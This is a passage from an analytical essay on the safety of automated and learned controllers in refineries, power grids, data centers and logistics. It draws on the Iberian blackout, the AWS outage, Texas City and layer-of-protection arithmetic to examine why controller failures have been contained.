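When vendors introduced MPC, engineers expected a model to last once they had tested the plant. Kern, in *What has industry learned about model-based multivariable control?*, writes that most models turned out to be short-lived. Several things change a plant's responses:

- A new crude contains a different mixture of molecules, so the same furnace temperature produces different amounts of each product.
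- Fouling, the build-up of deposits in heat exchangers and furnace tubes, slows the flow of heat, so the same temperature takes more fuel.
- Catalyst loses activity with age, so a reactor converts less oil at the same temperature.
- Technicians retune the basic loops underneath the controller, and Qin and Badgwell note that a large change may require a new model.

A crude can change overnight, while fouling and aging take weeks or months. Because MPC corrects its forecasts against the measurements at every cycle, a model can be quite wrong and still be useful. Suppose that a temperature has to rise by 10 degrees and the model predicts 2 degrees per tonne of steam. The controller adds 5 tonnes. Fouling has cut the true response to 1 degree per tonne, so the temperature rises by only 5. The controller sees the shortfall and adds 2.5 tonnes, then 1.25, and after four moves it is within a degree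 of the target. If k is the true response divided by the modeled one, then

next error = (1 − k) × current error

Here k is 0.5, so the error halves each time. The error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. If the true response is 5 degrees per tonne, k is 2.5, and the first move overshoots the target by 15 degrees. The correction then undershoots it by 22.5, and the swings keep growing. If the response has changed sign, every correction increases the error. The formula assumes that the plant settles between moves and that the controller corrects the whole error at once. Real controllers penalize abrupt moves, so they tolerate larger mistakes about the size of a response. A controller becomes sluggish if the response has weakened, but it can become dangerous if the response has strengthened or reversed.

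Feedback does not correct other errors. It brings a measured temperature to its target, but it does not show whether the target was good. The optimizer chooses a corner of the permitted region by comparing how strongly each move affects each product. If its estimates of those relative effects are wrong, it can hold the plant very steadily at the wrong corner. Feedback also cannot correct something that nobody measures, or that is measured only every four hours.

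Tan's remedy is a model that keeps learning. Kern, who sells a controller without detailed models, argues that constant updating doesn't address the real problem, because the next disturbance may not resemble the last one. Both have products to sell, but Kern's argument is consistent with the arithmetic above. Much of the success that people credit to good models came from measuring the right variable frequently. Another system can have that advantage whether its model comes from physics, a plant test or machine learning.

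### A learned controller on one column

The best-documented test of a learned controller in a process plant comes from ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. One of its columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, partly with a varying supply of waste heat from other processes. Conventional controls had not fully automated the column, and in 2022 operators were still adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

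Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that a reinforcement-learning program learned its control rule in about 30 trials on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked the rule against historical and live data. For six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators reviewed the program's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The program controlled the valves directly only after this period, and within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-offs) stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

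The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification, until the plant stopped for its annual maintenance. Over the following year it handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40 degrees Celsius and used about 40% less steam than manual control had. ENEOS reports that the controller has been in routine use for more than four years without a problem related to the model.

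The controller's record is good evidence that a learned rule can control a real distillation process for years. By Shook's figures, it has already outlasted most MPC applications. The record also counts against the idea that only first-principles models are safe enough for a chemical plant.

However, the evidence comes from one distillation column and from people with an interest in the system. Yokogawa, which developed it with ENEOS, sponsored the Control Global article, and a Yokogawa vice president wrote the one in Chemical Processing. A failed trial would probably not have led to either article. Even if the system did run for four years without a problem, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 0.75 problems a year. Neither article reports how often the rule-based limits blocked the controller's actions. The learned rule deserves most of the credit if they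 never did, but if they did so every week, the record mainly shows that the limits work.

The engineers also tested the controller on the column under favorable conditions. They chose a task with two valves, useful data and operators who already knew how to do it. Nothing in the reports suggests that a large disturbance tested the interlocks. A catalytic cracker with dozens of interacting set-points would be a much harder case, as would a site that skipped the six months of review.

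### Known laws and unknown settings

The physics of a power grid is at least as well understood as that of a refinery. Engineers can calculate the flow on every line from equations that have not changed in a century if they know what users have connected and how it will behave, but often they don't. Rooftop solar panels are too small for the grid operator to monitor individually, and a power station's protection may trip at a different voltage from the one in the rules. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes a shift from physics-based to software-based operation as electronic converters replace heavy rotating generators. A rotating generator's response to a disturbance comes partly from its own mass, while a converter's depends on its program, and the manufacturer may have chosen the settings.

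Logistics has no comparable laws. Tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, but that equation doesn't predict sales. Customers who hear of a shortage may buy more, as Alibaba's human buyers did during the lockdowns. Logistics also has no equivalent of catalyst activity, whose decline a chemist can at least partly predict. An ordering model therefore learns almost entirely from past behavior, and it needs quick feedback more than a refinery controller does.

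### Time to damage and time to act

"Slow" is only useful as a comparison. A process that takes an hour to do damage is slow if people notice and correct a fault in five minutes, and fast if they need a day. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

time ratio = time until damage ÷ time needed to detect the problem and act

Above 1, there is time to prevent the damage. Below 1, the damage comes first, however good the response.

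The ENEOS column gives a rough figure for a refinery-type process. Operators adjusted it about every 15 minutes to keep it in range, so an ordinary drift presumably took at least that long to matter. MPC acts about once a minute, so the ratio of drift time to the time between adjustments is about 15. For the operators the ratio was close to 1, which helps explain why they found the work demanding.

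The Texas dispatch program described earlier recalculates about every five minutes. If we assume an overloaded line can safely carry the excess for 15 minutes, the ratio of that time to the recalculation interval is 3. Voltage can rise out of control much faster. In Spain in April 2025, voltage began rising across the network at 12:32:00, and the first large block of generation disconnected 57 seconds later. A five-minute program would have had a ratio of about 0.2.

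Data centers have moved from one end of the scale toward the other. Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) still described cooling failures as tolerable for minutes rather than seconds. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives air-cooled servers a time constant of 5 to 10 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle, or slow down to protect themselves, about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped. Those tests used servers of up to 160 watts, and current ones run much hotter. In dense AI halls, Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) gives the time to critical temperatures as seconds, with little margin for an operator to intervene. (Schneider sells cooling equipment.)

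Throttling reduces computation but does not destroy the chip, and how much this matters depends on the workload. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with DLC* (2023) notes that a thermal shutdown during batch computing, such as training a neural network, does not directly affect revenue. Interrupting a service that answers customers does affect revenue directly.

The table sets these cases side by side, with the type of response that each ratio refers to.

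| Case | Time until damage | Response | Time to act | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column drifts | 15 minutes (inferred) | MPC | 1 minute | 15 |
| Overloaded power line | 15 minutes (assumed) | Grid dispatch | 5 minutes | 3 |
| Voltage runaway, Spain | 57 seconds | Grid dispatch | 5 minutes | 0.2 |
| Voltage runaway, Spain | 57 seconds | Automatic switching | 5 seconds (assumed) | 11 |
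| Cooling fails, air-cooled servers | 5–10 minutes | Set-point optimizer | 5 minutes | 1–2 |
| Cooling fails, liquid-cooled servers | 30 seconds | Set-point optimizer | 5 minutes | 0.1 |
| Cooling fails, liquid-cooled servers | 30 seconds | Automatic power cut | 2 seconds (assumed) | 15 |
| Stock runs out | 6.6 days (assumed) | New delivery | 14 days (assumed) | 0.5 |

These ratios are generous, since a controller may need several cycles to recognize a problem and the plant takes time to respond. The stock figures are invented and assume a warehouse with 33 extra units, as in the earlier example, unexpected demand of 5 more a day, and a supplier that needs two weeks. This process is slow, yet its ratio is the worst in the table apart from those that pair a five-minute program with an emergency lasting less than a minute.

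Comparing the speed of refineries and grids is misleading unless the comparison uses the same layer of control in each. A grid's protective relays act far faster than a refinery's MPC, but a refinery's relief valves act far faster than grid dispatch. Refineries also have fast events. At Garyville in 2022, gas at four times the design pressure reached a device through an open valve, and a controller acting once a minute could hardly have helped. Slowness therefore doesn't explain how refineries survived sudden failures. At most, it explains why MPC's own mistakes were survivable, because people and basic control loops have several chances to correct a controller that is gradually pushing a column in the wrong direction.

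An optimizer can also lower the ratio without taking part in the emergency, because the margin it leaves determines how long the damage takes. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a calculation that applies on the ground as well. When cooling stops, a unit warms at a rate equal to its power divided by its heat capacity. For 25 kilograms of equipment drawing 5 kilowatts, with a specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per degree, this is

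5,000 ÷ (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second

A margin of 25 degrees lasts about 62 seconds. If an optimizer saves electricity by letting the equipment run 10 degrees warmer, the remaining 15 degrees last about 37 seconds, and every safeguard has to work within that time. The study concludes that hardware has to cut the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the computing work elsewhere takes too long to save the chips. Owners can gain some time. *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, from Data Center Dynamics, reports a recommendation to add thermal inertia (more material that has to warm up first) and to keep the cooling running while backup systems take over.

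### The Iberian blackout

The time ratio does not account for failures that spread from one system to another. Refinery faults mostly do not spread this way. The Superior explosion was a disaster for the site and its neighbors, but it did not set off explosions at refineries in other states. Faults in grids and cloud services can spread much further.

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Earlier blackouts typically spread as overloaded lines tripped one after another, but in this one the voltage was too high.

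Voltage depends on reactive power, a component of alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power, such as a lightly loaded line, raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Large conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes, but Bialek notes that only ten were doing this in Spain that day, with few in the south, where much of the solar power was. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. According to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability.

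The collapse followed from there:

1. From 12:03, power on the Iberian grid oscillated for about five minutes. Bialek attributes this to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. A second, well-known type of oscillation across Europe followed at 12:19.
2. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, as their protocol prescribed. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.
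3. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They absorbed less reactive power as a result, which raised the voltage further.
4. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained.
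5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe. The last link to France failed five seconds later.

Operators could still have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Operators in Spain switch the reactors by hand, and they ran out of time to connect more.

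The voltage margin was also very thin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), which summarizes the 472-page report, explains that Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so disconnections could begin at about the top of the permitted range. Some plants tripped below the required threshold. Understanding the physics did not help, because the problem was in thousands of settings that no one had compared. The causes of many of the smaller disconnections are still unknown.

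Automation played a large part in the blackout. Automatic protection disconnected the generators, and fixed-ratio controls at wind and solar plants made the voltage swings larger. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to restore the balance of supply and demand, activated as designed but could not stop the collapse. Bialek adds that it pushed the voltage still higher, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power. But this automation followed fixed rules and settings, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists no AI system among the causes. The reactors had too little automation, and the panel recommends controlling them automatically. Spain has since begun using renewable plants to control voltage, and by late October 2026 the grid operator had cleared 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts capable of it, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW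 de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026).

Automatic trips alone may not explain Containment. Shutting down a refinery unit usually removes the danger it poses, but on the Spanish grid, each trip protected one plant and increased the stress on the rest. Trips worked in refineries because the danger was usually local to the unit, and a new system may have all the same trips without that property.

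### The AWS outage

Cloud services can fail in a similar way without any physical quantity going out of range. Starting on the night of October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. A program called the Planner regularly writes an updated list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the list. They run in separate groups of data centers so the work can continue if one group fails.

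That night the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in force, and was then unusually delayed.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted old lists as part of its routine clean-up, including the one now in force.

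The database's address record was now empty, and the automation could not repair it. Programs that needed a new connection failed immediately. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the source and over two and a half hours to restore the addresses. Because the damage began at once, the time ratio was practically zero, and people could only shorten the outage.

Problems continued after the database was restored. The system that manages Amazon's servers no longer had a current record of which ones it could use. It tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that the attempts expired before they finished and had to start again. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually had to hold back incoming work. Later, automatic health checks took working capacity out of service because they tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Engineers stopped this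 by switching off the automatic response. Some customers in other parts of the world also temporarily lost access to a data-analysis service because its software relied on a login function in Virginia.

An ordinary timing error in conventional software caused the outage so, like the blackout, it was not an AI failure. Amazon could not simply do without the automation, because services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of address records. The case is relevant to AI infrastructure because an AI controller in a data center or a warehouse would depend on services like these, and could lose its data or its connection just when conditions were unusual.

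### One model at many sites

The three Enactors would have protected Amazon against a power cut in one group of data centers, but not against a flaw in the program that all three shared. This flaw could occur only with at least two copies of the program. Engineers call the failure of several parts at once from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

A shared flaw can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. If each of three copies is out of action 1% of the time and they fail independently, all three are out together 0.0001% of the time. A shared flaw that disables all three 0.1% of the time raises that figure about a thousandfold, and adding a fourth copy with the same flaw would make practically no difference.

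Physical equipment can also share flaws. In the Iberian blackout, data from two makers of solar inverters showed that rooftop systems tended to disconnect as the transmission voltage rose. Each system is tiny, but large numbers with similar settings behave like one large power station that nobody can monitor. Liquid cooling creates a smaller version of this problem within a data hall, since one cooling failure can affect several racks' worth of equipment. Uptime Institute (2025) raises this concern for multiple server chassis.

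Refineries had some protection against modeling errors shared across plants, almost by accident. One vendor, AspenTech, accounted for about 60% of the refining applications in Qin and Badgwell's survey, so a flaw in its software could have reached many plants. But because the units differed and first-principles models were too expensive, engineers fitted a separate model to each unit, and an error in one plant's model was not repeated in the next plant's.

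A company that trains one AI model and installs it everywhere gives up this protection. Suppose that 100 sites each have a 1% chance a year of a serious control error. If the errors are independent, there will be about one a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the sites run one model with a shared flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, the average is still one error a year, but all 100 sites fail together about once a century. A grid with enough reserve to lose one or two large power stations can cope with the independent errors but not with 100 at once.

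The shared model would also look safer than it is. If a hundred sites run independently for a year with no errors, they provide 100 years of evidence, and the rule of three puts the error rate below 3% a year. For a flaw that would affect every site together, the same year counts as roughly one trial and provides almost no evidence about a 1% risk. Refinery controller-years are closer to independent, though not fully so.

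A single model also has advantages. A hundred sites can pool their data, and the company can correct an error everywhere as soon as one site finds it. AWS disabled the faulty automation worldwide, which would have taken far longer with a different program in every region. Correcting every site at once helps most when the flaw appears at one site before the others. A company can make that more likely by installing each new version at a few sites and waiting before it updates the rest, although a trial that ends in spring won't reveal a flaw that appears only in a heat wave.

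## How much is owed to independent safety systems, regulation and cautious engineers?

Neither well-understood physics nor slow processes alone can explain Containment. The safeguards around the controller may explain more of it. Refineries have hardware that stops a unit whatever the optimizer is doing. The law requires their owners to study hazards and review changes, and their engineers have a reputation for caution. There is a much stronger case that the hardware contributes to Containment than that the engineers' caution does.

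### What stops a bad controller

Consider an invented distillation column whose MPC controller has a bad model and keeps pushing the pressure up. Several safeguards can stop it:

1. Engineers bound the controller's moves. If it may raise the pressure set-point by at most half a pound per square inch (psi) a minute, and never above 100 psi, a controller that starts at 90 psi needs 20 minutes to do its worst.
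2. An alarm sounds at 105 psi. The pressure can get that far if, for example, the controller has added more heat than the condenser can remove.
3. The operator can switch MPC off and adjust the basic loops by hand.
4. At 112 psi an automatic trip shuts off the heat. The trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, and takes no instructions from the controller.
5. At 120 psi a relief valve opens and sends vapor to a flare, which burns it.

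The bounds on the controller's moves work however bad its model is, so they suit a learned controller as well as a conventional one. Google's cooling AI had such bounds, with a local control system checking each instruction against the operators' limits.

Operator override is less dependable. The operator has to notice the alarm, understand it, have time to act and still know how to run the column by hand, and may miss the alarm if many others sound at once. Analysts therefore often assume that an operator fails one time in ten, and they assume a higher rate unless the alarm is clear, the response is written down and there is enough time.

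Operators can override the safeguards too. A trip that stops a pump when its flow is low would also keep the pump from starting, so staff bypass some trips during startup and restore them afterwards. The unit may therefore have fewer layers of protection during startup, one of its most dangerous periods.

### The independence rule in numbers

IEC 61511, the international standard for trip systems in process plants, requires the trip to be separate enough from ordinary control that a control failure cannot compromise it. The controller and the trip may not share a sensor whose failure would both cause the dangerous situation and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

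Engineers do this analysis with a method called layer of protection analysis:

harm per year = dangerous control failures per year × the chance that every layer fails

Suppose the control system drives the column toward a dangerous pressure once in ten years, a figure analysts commonly use. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. If the layers are independent, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one accident in a million years.

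Suppose that a fifth of the control failures happen because the controller's pressure sensor reads low. If the trip uses the same sensor, the trip won't act in those cases. If the alarm uses it as well, only the relief valve is left.

| Arrangement | Harm from sensor failures, per year | Harm from other control failures, per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 0.0000002 | 0.0000008 | 1,000,000 years |
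| Controller and trip share a sensor | 0.00002 | 0.0000008 | 48,000 years |
| Controller, trip and alarm share a sensor | 0.0002 | 0.0000008 | 5,000 years |

Sharing one inexpensive instrument makes the column about 20 times more dangerous in the second arrangement and 200 times in the third. A better trip would hardly help. Making the trip in the second arrangement ten times as reliable would reduce the accident rate only from one in 48,000 years to one in 50,000.

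A furnace is at greater risk because a relief valve does not protect an overheated tube. Without the relief valve, the calculation gives one accident in 10,000 years if the sensors are separate, and one in 50 years if the controller, trip and alarm share a single sensor. The drifting thermometer in the earlier furnace example is therefore a much smaller problem if the trip has its own thermometer.

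An optimizer can also change the first number in the formula. The usual figure of one dangerous control failure in ten years does not reflect how close to its limits the plant runs. If a smaller back-off triples the number of disturbances that reach the alarm, it also triples the harm, but the written analysis stays the same until somebody updates it.

The trip's reliability can change unnoticed too. A broken trip looks exactly like a working one until someone tests it or needs it, so its chance of failing depends on how often staff test it:

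chance of failure ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A trip that breaks at a rate of 0.02 a year has a 1% chance of failing when needed if staff test it annually. If they test it only at a turnaround every five years, the chance is 5%.

By conventional estimates, safety layers with separate sensors and annual tests stop all but one in 100,000 of the controller's dangerous failures. Real layers are never perfectly independent, but even if this estimate is too favorable by a factor of 100, they still stop 999 failures out of 1,000. This is enough to hide large differences between good and bad controllers, so we can learn little about the quality of a refinery's optimizers from its safety record. We also can't confirm the size of the effect from the record, because it contains so few units without these layers.

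### What the rules require

Two federal rules cover most American refineries. The process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in force since 1992, protects workers. The risk management program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is meant mainly to protect people outside the refinery. EPA modeled its strictest tier on OSHA's standard, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the rule by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

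Both rules require a process hazard analysis. A team that includes operating staff examines the unit to identify what could go wrong, what would happen if the controls failed, and which safeguards exist. The owner must repeat or update the analysis at least every five years, and must also document the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows, and the consequences of operating outside them.

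Before changing the process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the owner has to record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and someone has to authorize the change. Engineers call this management of change. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt.

A new MPC limit clearly requires such a review if it moves a constraint past the documented safe limit. OSHA's non-binding guidance also counts new operating conditions intended to improve yield or quality as changes, along with revisions to computer programs, alarms and interlocks. A refinery that follows the guidance would therefore review the installation of MPC. But if an engineer later moves a constraint within the documented range, the site can easily treat this as ordinary operation.

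A plant can also lose margin when no limit changes. In the furnace example, MPC raised the average temperature to 496.7 degrees under an unchanged limit. If better tuning later halved the variation again, the target could rise to 498.4. A review of the original installation might have considered the first step, but the second could easily be treated as routine maintenance. The five-year hazard analysis is the best chance to notice the total increase, provided that the team looks at the plant's actual operating temperatures.

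### The rules in late 2026

EPA's rule has changed direction repeatedly. According to the Office of Management and Budget, EPA expanded the rule in 2017, repealed several major parts of that expansion in 2019, and expanded the rule again in 2024. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to withdraw or weaken many of the 2024 additions, including those on outside audits and employee participation. One of the additions required refineries to study whether they could replace a hazardous process with a safer one. *EPA RMP Update*, by the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains that the proposal would drop this requirement for existing refineries but keep it for new processes in the strictest tier. EPA estimates that the changes would save companies around $240 million a year. In August, Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk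 Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule before the end of the year, but none appears to have followed by early December.

The proposal leaves hazard analysis and management of change in place, so it would not greatly alter the rules' effect on MPC. EPA wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the standards "would reduce or have reduced" accidental releases. Such data cannot exist yet for several of the 2024 duties, which take effect only in May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Even long-standing duties would be hard to evaluate, because serious accidents are rare and almost every large refinery is subject to the same rules. The lack of data therefore doesn't show that a safeguard is useless, just as it doesn't show that an optimizer is safe.

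OSHA has long planned to update its own standard, but Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists the update among projects on which the agency expects to take no action within 12 months.

The CSB can only recommend changes. *Instructor Guide*, a training manual for refinery workers by Bateson, de Leon-Minch and Delp, explains that the agency issues no fines. The CSB is small and its future is uncertain. The White House sought to close it in 2025, but Congress gave it $14 million for 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) shows that the president again requested no funding for 2027 and a House committee again kept the $14 million. A stopgap law funds federal agencies only until December 11, 2026, KFBK News Radio's *Trump Signs Stopgap Bill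 To Avert Government Shutdown* (2026) reported.

The CSB is still active. In August 2026 it published its final report on a fatal explosion at a Pennsylvania coke plant, and in November it renewed a warning about shutoff valves that workers can close from a distance. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) describes three accidents from 2019 in which staff could not safely stop the flow of material feeding a fire. One was at a Philadelphia refinery, where about 676,000 pounds of hydrocarbons escaped. The accident caused $750 million in damage, and the refinery never reopened. In 2024 the CSB asked EPA and OSHA to strengthen their rules on such valves, and both recommendations are still open. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Study* (2024) concluded that the industry had not fully recognized how important this equipment is.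 We therefore can't assume that every refinery has all the safety layers an engineer would want.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 164-foot distillation column after a shutdown of about a month. BP's interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) describes what happened. The level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet of the column, and it already read 100% when the day shift arrived. At 9:52 a.m. operators began feeding in more liquid, at 20,000 barrels a day, while the valve for the heavy product was closed. A faulty flow meter showed some product leaving, which may have misled the operator at the control board.

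By the time heavy product began flowing out, shortly before 1 p.m., the operators had added about 2,600 barrels to a column that holds about 3,700. The hot product passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed from 126 to 260 degrees Fahrenheit in nine minutes. The pressure rose enough to open the relief valves, which discharged into a 1950s drum with an open stack instead of a flare. The drum could not hold the flow, so liquid and vapor came out of the top of the stack, and the vapor exploded. Fifteen people died and more than 170 were injured. Many of them were in or near temporary trailers set up for work on another unit.

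The relief valves protected the column, but the system they discharged into endangered everyone nearby. BP put the trailers through its process for reviewing changes, but the review never considered a large release from the stack. In October 2004 the review allowed work on the nearest trailer to go ahead but did not approve it for occupancy. People moved in within weeks anyway, and most of those who died were in that trailer.

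BP's interim report put much of the blame on operators and supervisors. It found that they skipped steps in the startup procedure, which was out of date, and that following it would have prevented the accident. The CSB's official investigation, completed in 2007, looked further up the organization. It found that BP had cut costs for years, that staff began the startup with instruments they knew to be faulty, and that some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Operators had let the level or pressure go abnormally high in most of the column's startups since 2000, so practical drift, in Snook's sense, began well before the explosion.

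At the CSB's urging, BP also appointed an independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had relied too much on injury rates, which measure slips and falls much better than the risk of an explosion. It found significant problems with the safety culture at all five refineries, though some were far better than others. The panel also wrote that it did not believe the problems were limited to BP. It had not examined other companies, so this was an informed opinion rather than a finding. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that refining as a whole has a conservative culture.

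Someone who trusts the refinery record can fairly reply that no optimizer overfilled the column at Texas City. The causes were in startup, maintenance, staffing and the location of some trailers, and a company can be careless about all of these while its control engineers choose sensible constraints for MPC. An automatic controller that compared the flow into the column with the flow out might have prevented the accident. The CSB later recommended that BP equip its columns with multiple level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling.

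This answer is right about the immediate causes, but it separates steady operation too sharply from the rest of the refinery's work. The instruments, relief systems and operators that failed during the startup were also meant to contain a bad controller during steady operation, so a company that leaves a level gauge unrepaired weakens its protection in both.

Steady operation can also cause damage that leads to an accident later. In 2010 a heat exchanger burst at the end of a startup at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. Hydrogen had attacked the hot steel, causing damage that builds up over years of operation. Bateson and colleagues note that management had relied on design figures rather than data from actual operating conditions. In 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The CSB found that the sulfur content of the crude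 had risen considerably over the years, though it stayed within the unit's design limits, and that the increase had probably sped up the corrosion.

There is no sign that MPC was responsible in either case. But if running nearer the limits harms equipment, much of that harm would probably be slow damage like this, and the final break could come during a startup. So the date of an accident is weak evidence of its cause. These cases also come from three different companies, so cautious engineers cannot explain much of Containment. Refineries that were careless in important ways went for years without a disaster, and their hardware is a more likely reason than their culture.

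### Safeguards on the grid

A trip works only if the equipment has a safe state to go to. A refinery unit usually reaches that state once the heat and feed are cut off and the pressure is released. A power grid as a whole has no such state, because its customers need electricity all the time.

Individual parts of a power grid have something close to the refinery's independent trip. Protective relays measure the current and voltage on a line or at a generator, and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if they detect a fault. They act on their own measurements, without a command from the dispatch program.

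Grid operators also follow a rule called N-1, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one element. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city. If one fails, the other two can carry 200, so the operator may send no more than 200 megawatts over all three. An optimizer will use the full 200 whenever that is profitable, but it may not use the remaining 100. This limit is stronger than a typical refinery constraint because the margin is compulsory and people outside the company can check it. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards on this rule and on relay maintenance. The standards have been binding since 2007, and companies that break them can face large fines.

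N-1 offers less protection when one AI model makes the same mistake at many sites, because each site may count as a separate element. A trip that protects its own equipment can also make matters worse for everyone else.

Suppose that demand pushes the three lines to 80 megawatts each, beyond what N-1 allows, and one of them fails. The other two then carry 120 each. If their relays trip at 110, both lines shut off undamaged, but the city loses all its power. If the relays trip only at 150, the operators have some time to disconnect 40 megawatts of demand, and the rest of the city keeps its power. The higher setting exposes the lines to more wear and some risk of damage.

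In August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line because its settings did not distinguish the line's high current and low voltage from a distant short circuit. Other lines then tripped in a cascade that cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Relays on important American lines now generally have to tolerate 150% of the line's rating. The generator trips in the Iberian blackout harmed the wider grid in a similar way.

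### Safeguards in data centers and logistics

Data centers protect their equipment well. Breakers cut off faulty circuits, chips slow down or switch off when they get too hot, and batteries and generators take over when the grid fails. Most of these devices work without the cooling optimizer. An overheated chip that switches itself off is as good an example of an independent layer as a refinery trip, as long as the AI controlling the cooling cannot change the chip's temperature limit.

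The same devices can harm the grid. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Nearby data centers switched to backup power to protect their servers, as their owners intended. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once, according to NERC's review. The voltage rose, and grid operators had to lower it. Regulators are now writing rules for such loads.

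Data centers must follow fire and electrical codes and ordinary worker safety rules, but a cooling optimizer does not normally fall under OSHA's process safety standard. The pressure to keep servers running comes mainly from contracts. Suppose a contract refunds 30% of the monthly bill when a service is available less than 99% of the time. A 14-hour outage in a 31-day month cuts availability to 98.1%, and the customer gets the same refund whether it lost nothing or a million dollars. The contract gives the owner a reason to avoid outages, but nobody has to do a hazard analysis or review a new temperature limit before using it.

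In logistics, trips exist mainly for machines. A warehouse robot has an emergency stop, and sensors can halt it when a person comes too close. An algorithm that orders stock has no real equivalent. Companies can cap the size of an order or require a manager to approve unusual ones, much like the bounds on MPC's moves. But these checks often use the same sales data as the algorithm, so bad data could mislead both, as with the shared pressure sensor. Stopping the algorithm isn't safe for long either, because the shelves will empty if nobody orders stock. A separate stock count and a second supplier may be the closest equivalent to a protection layer.

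| Safeguard | Refinery | Grid | Data center | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded moves | Limits on set-points | Limits on generators and lines | Limits on set-points | Caps on orders |
| Override | Unit operator | Control-room operator | Facility staff, if there is time | Buyer or planner |
| Independent trip | Separate trip system | Protective relays | Breakers, thermal shutdown | Emergency stops on machines, none for stock |
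| Last resort | Relief valve | Disconnecting customers | Backup power | Reserve stock, second supplier |
| Main source of duties | Safety law | Binding reliability standards | Mostly contracts | Mostly contracts, safety law for machines |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act may add a legal duty for some of these systems that are now covered only by contracts. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refineries and warehouses are not on this list. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document the system, and design it to keep logs and to let people oversee and stop it. Such logs would record information that refinery accident reports lack.

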